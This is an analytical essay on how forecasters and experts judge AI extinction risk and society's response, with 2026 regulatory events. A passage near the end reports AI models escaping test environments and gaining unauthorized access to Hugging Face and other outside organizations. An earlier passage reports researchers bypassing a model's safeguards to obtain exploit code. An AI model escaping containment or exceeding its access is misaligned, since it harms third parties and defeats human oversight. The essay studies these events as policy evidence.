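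On average, the most informative question for the superforecasters was whether AI systems would, by 2050, cause more than a million deaths that no human intended and a panel of experts would then judge that the world's collective response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Learning the answer would remove an average of 6.34% of their uncertainty. They gave the event a 6% chance, and if it happened they would multiply their extinction forecasts by an average of 23.

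This is only limited evidence that skeptics rely on society to respond well, because only seven people answered and one strong opinion accounted for much of the score. The question also combines a million unintended deaths with a failed response, and the deaths alone would probably alarm a skeptic even if governments responded superbly. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask about the same deaths followed by an effective response, so the failed response could account for most of the 23-fold increase or very little of it. They also did not ask the experts this question, so the result cannot show whether the two sides differ.

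Five experts did answer a question about a warning shot that did not require any deaths. It asked about AI systems shutting many people in some country out of an important part of life by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting. On average, the experts would multiply their extinction forecasts by 1.9 if this happened. The person who proposed the event had included an insufficient response, such as "security theater", but FRI left this out of the final question, so the experts had to form their own view of how people would react.

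Their answer is consistent with the idea that warnings can make people safer, because a warning shot is also evidence of danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is hard to control, and that only then is there a risk of extinction, which is 50% unless people respond. A warning shot comes 80% of the time if AI is hard to control and 10% of the time if it is easy, and it leads people to halve the danger. Before any warning, the risk of extinction is 6%. After one, there is a 67% chance that AI is hard to control, and the risk is 16.7% even with the response. The warning would lower the forecast only if the response removed more than about 92% of the danger.

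The experts' higher forecasts therefore do not show that they expected society to fail. The type of warning may also matter, because frozen bank accounts might provoke a weaker reaction than mass deaths. In the 2023 study, FRI asked about two separate events by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% was below their original 25%, mostly because they thought such deaths would make leaders and the public take the danger seriously. Their individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

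The skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 1.3% when they assumed that two such disasters would happen. They had expected AI to remain fairly harmless until 2030 and society to respond well to early signs of harm. Rosenberg and colleagues note that two such disasters would prove them wrong on both counts. The two groups' medians would then differ by a factor of 13 instead of 250. This suggests that they disagree much more about whether such disasters will happen than about how dangerous the world would be afterwards. To isolate their views of society's response, FRI would have to ask both groups about the same accident twice, once with an effective response and once with a weak one.

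## Have later events and forecasts favored either side?

Nobody can check the extinction forecasts for decades, but events since 2022 have tested some of the beliefs behind them. The experts predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than the skeptics did. The evidence on society's response is mixed. Governments have intervened before any mass deaths, as some skeptics predicted, but it is doubtful that their measures so far would contain a dangerous system.

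### AI progress and the time left to respond

The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
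|---|---|---|
| Top AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. A fair estimate is that the four results together favor the experts' view of AI progress by something like 3 to 1. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they are far from independent because better language models probably led to all of them. The results surprised the experts too, since they had given each one less than a 50% chance.

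Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI specialists were right to expect it.

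Faster progress matters to the argument about society because several XPT teams thought people's chances depended on how much time they had. If dangerous systems arrive ten years earlier than a skeptic expected, governments lose ten years to pass laws, train inspectors and learn from small accidents. The less concerned participants had also expected regulation or some other obstacle to interrupt the scaling laws. Any obstacles that appeared before mid-2025 slowed AI less than the forecasts implied. This counts somewhat against the skeptics' expectation, although they may just have underrated the technology.

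None of this settles who is right about 2100. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so a forecaster who always expected things to carry on as before would do well on them, even in a world heading for an AI catastrophe, until shortly before it happened.

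The early questions may also be slightly unfair to skeptics. One commenter on the tournament pointed out that a prediction of slow AI progress can be proved wrong within a couple of years, while an overly bold prediction about 2040 cannot be proved wrong until then. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

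### Who is better placed to judge governments?

Skeptics can accept that they underrated the technology and still claim to understand politics better. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions similar to whether a legislature will act, whether rival states will cooperate and whether generals will give up control of their weapons.

The objection that AI has no precedents is more convincing about the technology than about society's response to it. Governments have dealt with dangerous technologies before, including nuclear power, aircraft and laboratory pathogens, so a forecaster has past cases to draw on. But the forecast depends on which case is used. Commercial aviation became very safe because investigators could study one crash after another, whereas states built thousands of nuclear weapons even though they knew exactly what the weapons did. Knowing how governments respond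 also helps less if a forecaster is wrong about when the technology will arrive, since a law that would have been adequate in 2060 may come too late for a system built in 2035.

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop that was an early attempt to combine both kinds of knowledge. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists took part, and five or six answered a typical question. They gave a 10% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. A disaster counted only if a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council expressed public concern about it. So the group thought that even after such a public statement, the limit would probably not follow in time. The limit was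 a drastic measure with a short deadline, and participants might have given milder measures a better chance. Still, the forecast distinguishes official concern from government action, which the XPT's questions never did.

### What a new panel expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since asked AI experts and superforecasters directly about society's response through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that also includes the general public. LEAP is separate from the XPT, so its results cannot show whether the 2022 participants have changed their minds. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the main results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

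The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought it as likely as not to come by 2035. The superforecasters in this panel clearly took the risk of harm on this scale seriously. If both sides in the XPT did too, they would disagree less about whether a warning comes than about how people respond to it.

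Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with military systems next. That conflicts with the view of the XPT skeptic who doubted that people would let AI control anything dangerous enough, although the threshold of 50 deaths is far below a tenth of humanity. The kind of harm also limits how much people would learn from it. After a power failure that kills 60 people, engineers might make the grid more reliable without anyone preparing for an AI that resists correction.

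Both experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On this question, the superforecasters' political knowledge did not lead them to a different answer from the experts'. Forecasters who expected a restriction early pointed to the EU's new powers and to Anthropic, which had voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Those who expected it late argued that such voluntary restraint makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after it comes out.

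FRI asked the panel about catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. With rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median was 10%. FRI's overview reports these medians only for experts, so it does not show whether superforecasters are still less worried about catastrophe. The two figures are close, perhaps by coincidence, to the XPT's medians of 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Disagreement about the speed of AI progress could therefore be enough to produce a gap as large as the XPT's, although the XPT's closing survey suggests that timelines explained only part of that gap.

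Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some expected "warning events" to prompt protective rules before an AI disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, a more explicit version of the XPT's warning-shot argument. Rapid progress might also damage the institutions that would have to respond. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

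### An American order and a company's retreat

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut down both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented and reports that it came from the Commerce Department. FRI does not count the order toward the panel's question, because Anthropic had already released the models.

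The less worried members of XPT team 337 had expected regulation once AI became a risk, and the order is decent evidence for their view. It shows that a government can interfere with a leading AI company. The order took three days, was not prompted by any deaths, and disrupted a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The order may not have made anyone safer. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's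 later tests, several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but if it is correct, a determined attacker could have used another model.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster reports of serious bypasses. These precautions are useful against people who misuse AI, but they offer less protection against an AI with harmful goals of its own, the danger many XPT participants had in mind. Restricting a model to American users would not help much against that danger either.

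The government also had no settled rules for what evidence should stop a release or allow it to resume. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and reports that OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request. Officials who can act this quickly by letter could be very useful in an emergency if they recognize that it is one.

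Companies' own promises have been less durable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which fits the worry on team 337 that competition and profit would override caution. The decision is weak evidence of whether companies would accept a pause that applied to everyone, because a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. In June, Anthropic asked for strong regulation covering all leading developers equally.

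### European powers and escaped agents

One member of XPT team 341 imagined that some countries could make AI research safer by law without waiting for a worldwide treaty. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this, and it applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, has been able to demand documents, examine models and require companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Some XPT participants had expected people to dismiss this kind of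 danger as too strange, but EU law now covers it.

Other parts of the system are behind schedule. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning specific uses of AI it considers dangerous, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for market supervision (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

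The Act's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. During tests at Anthropic, a Claude model also reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Skeptics in the XPT had relied on people refusing to give AI control over dangerous things. Team 341 objected in 2022 that AI might not need to be given control, and nobody had given these models control of the systems they entered. The breaches show that AI models can escape, though they were far from a catastrophe and launch systems are presumably harder to reach than a website.

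Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and demanded more (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The monitoring question is relevant to the XPT's concealment scenarios, because a regulator who relies on companies' reports will miss whatever the companies fail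 to see.

It is unclear whether the law covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers say that this exempts testing too. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the people who described the Commission's plans to Bloomberg thought the breaches might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This matters for the XPT argument because the scenario that worried team 336 begins inside a laboratory, and a law that applies only when a company offers its model to customers would come too late to prevent it.

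Public pressure may push governments further. Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. EU leaders hope this will make a global agreement easier. But voters who object to data centers may not be worried about extinction, and might be satisfied by measures that do nothing to reduce that risk.

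Stanciuc reports that formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. As of December 6, about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.
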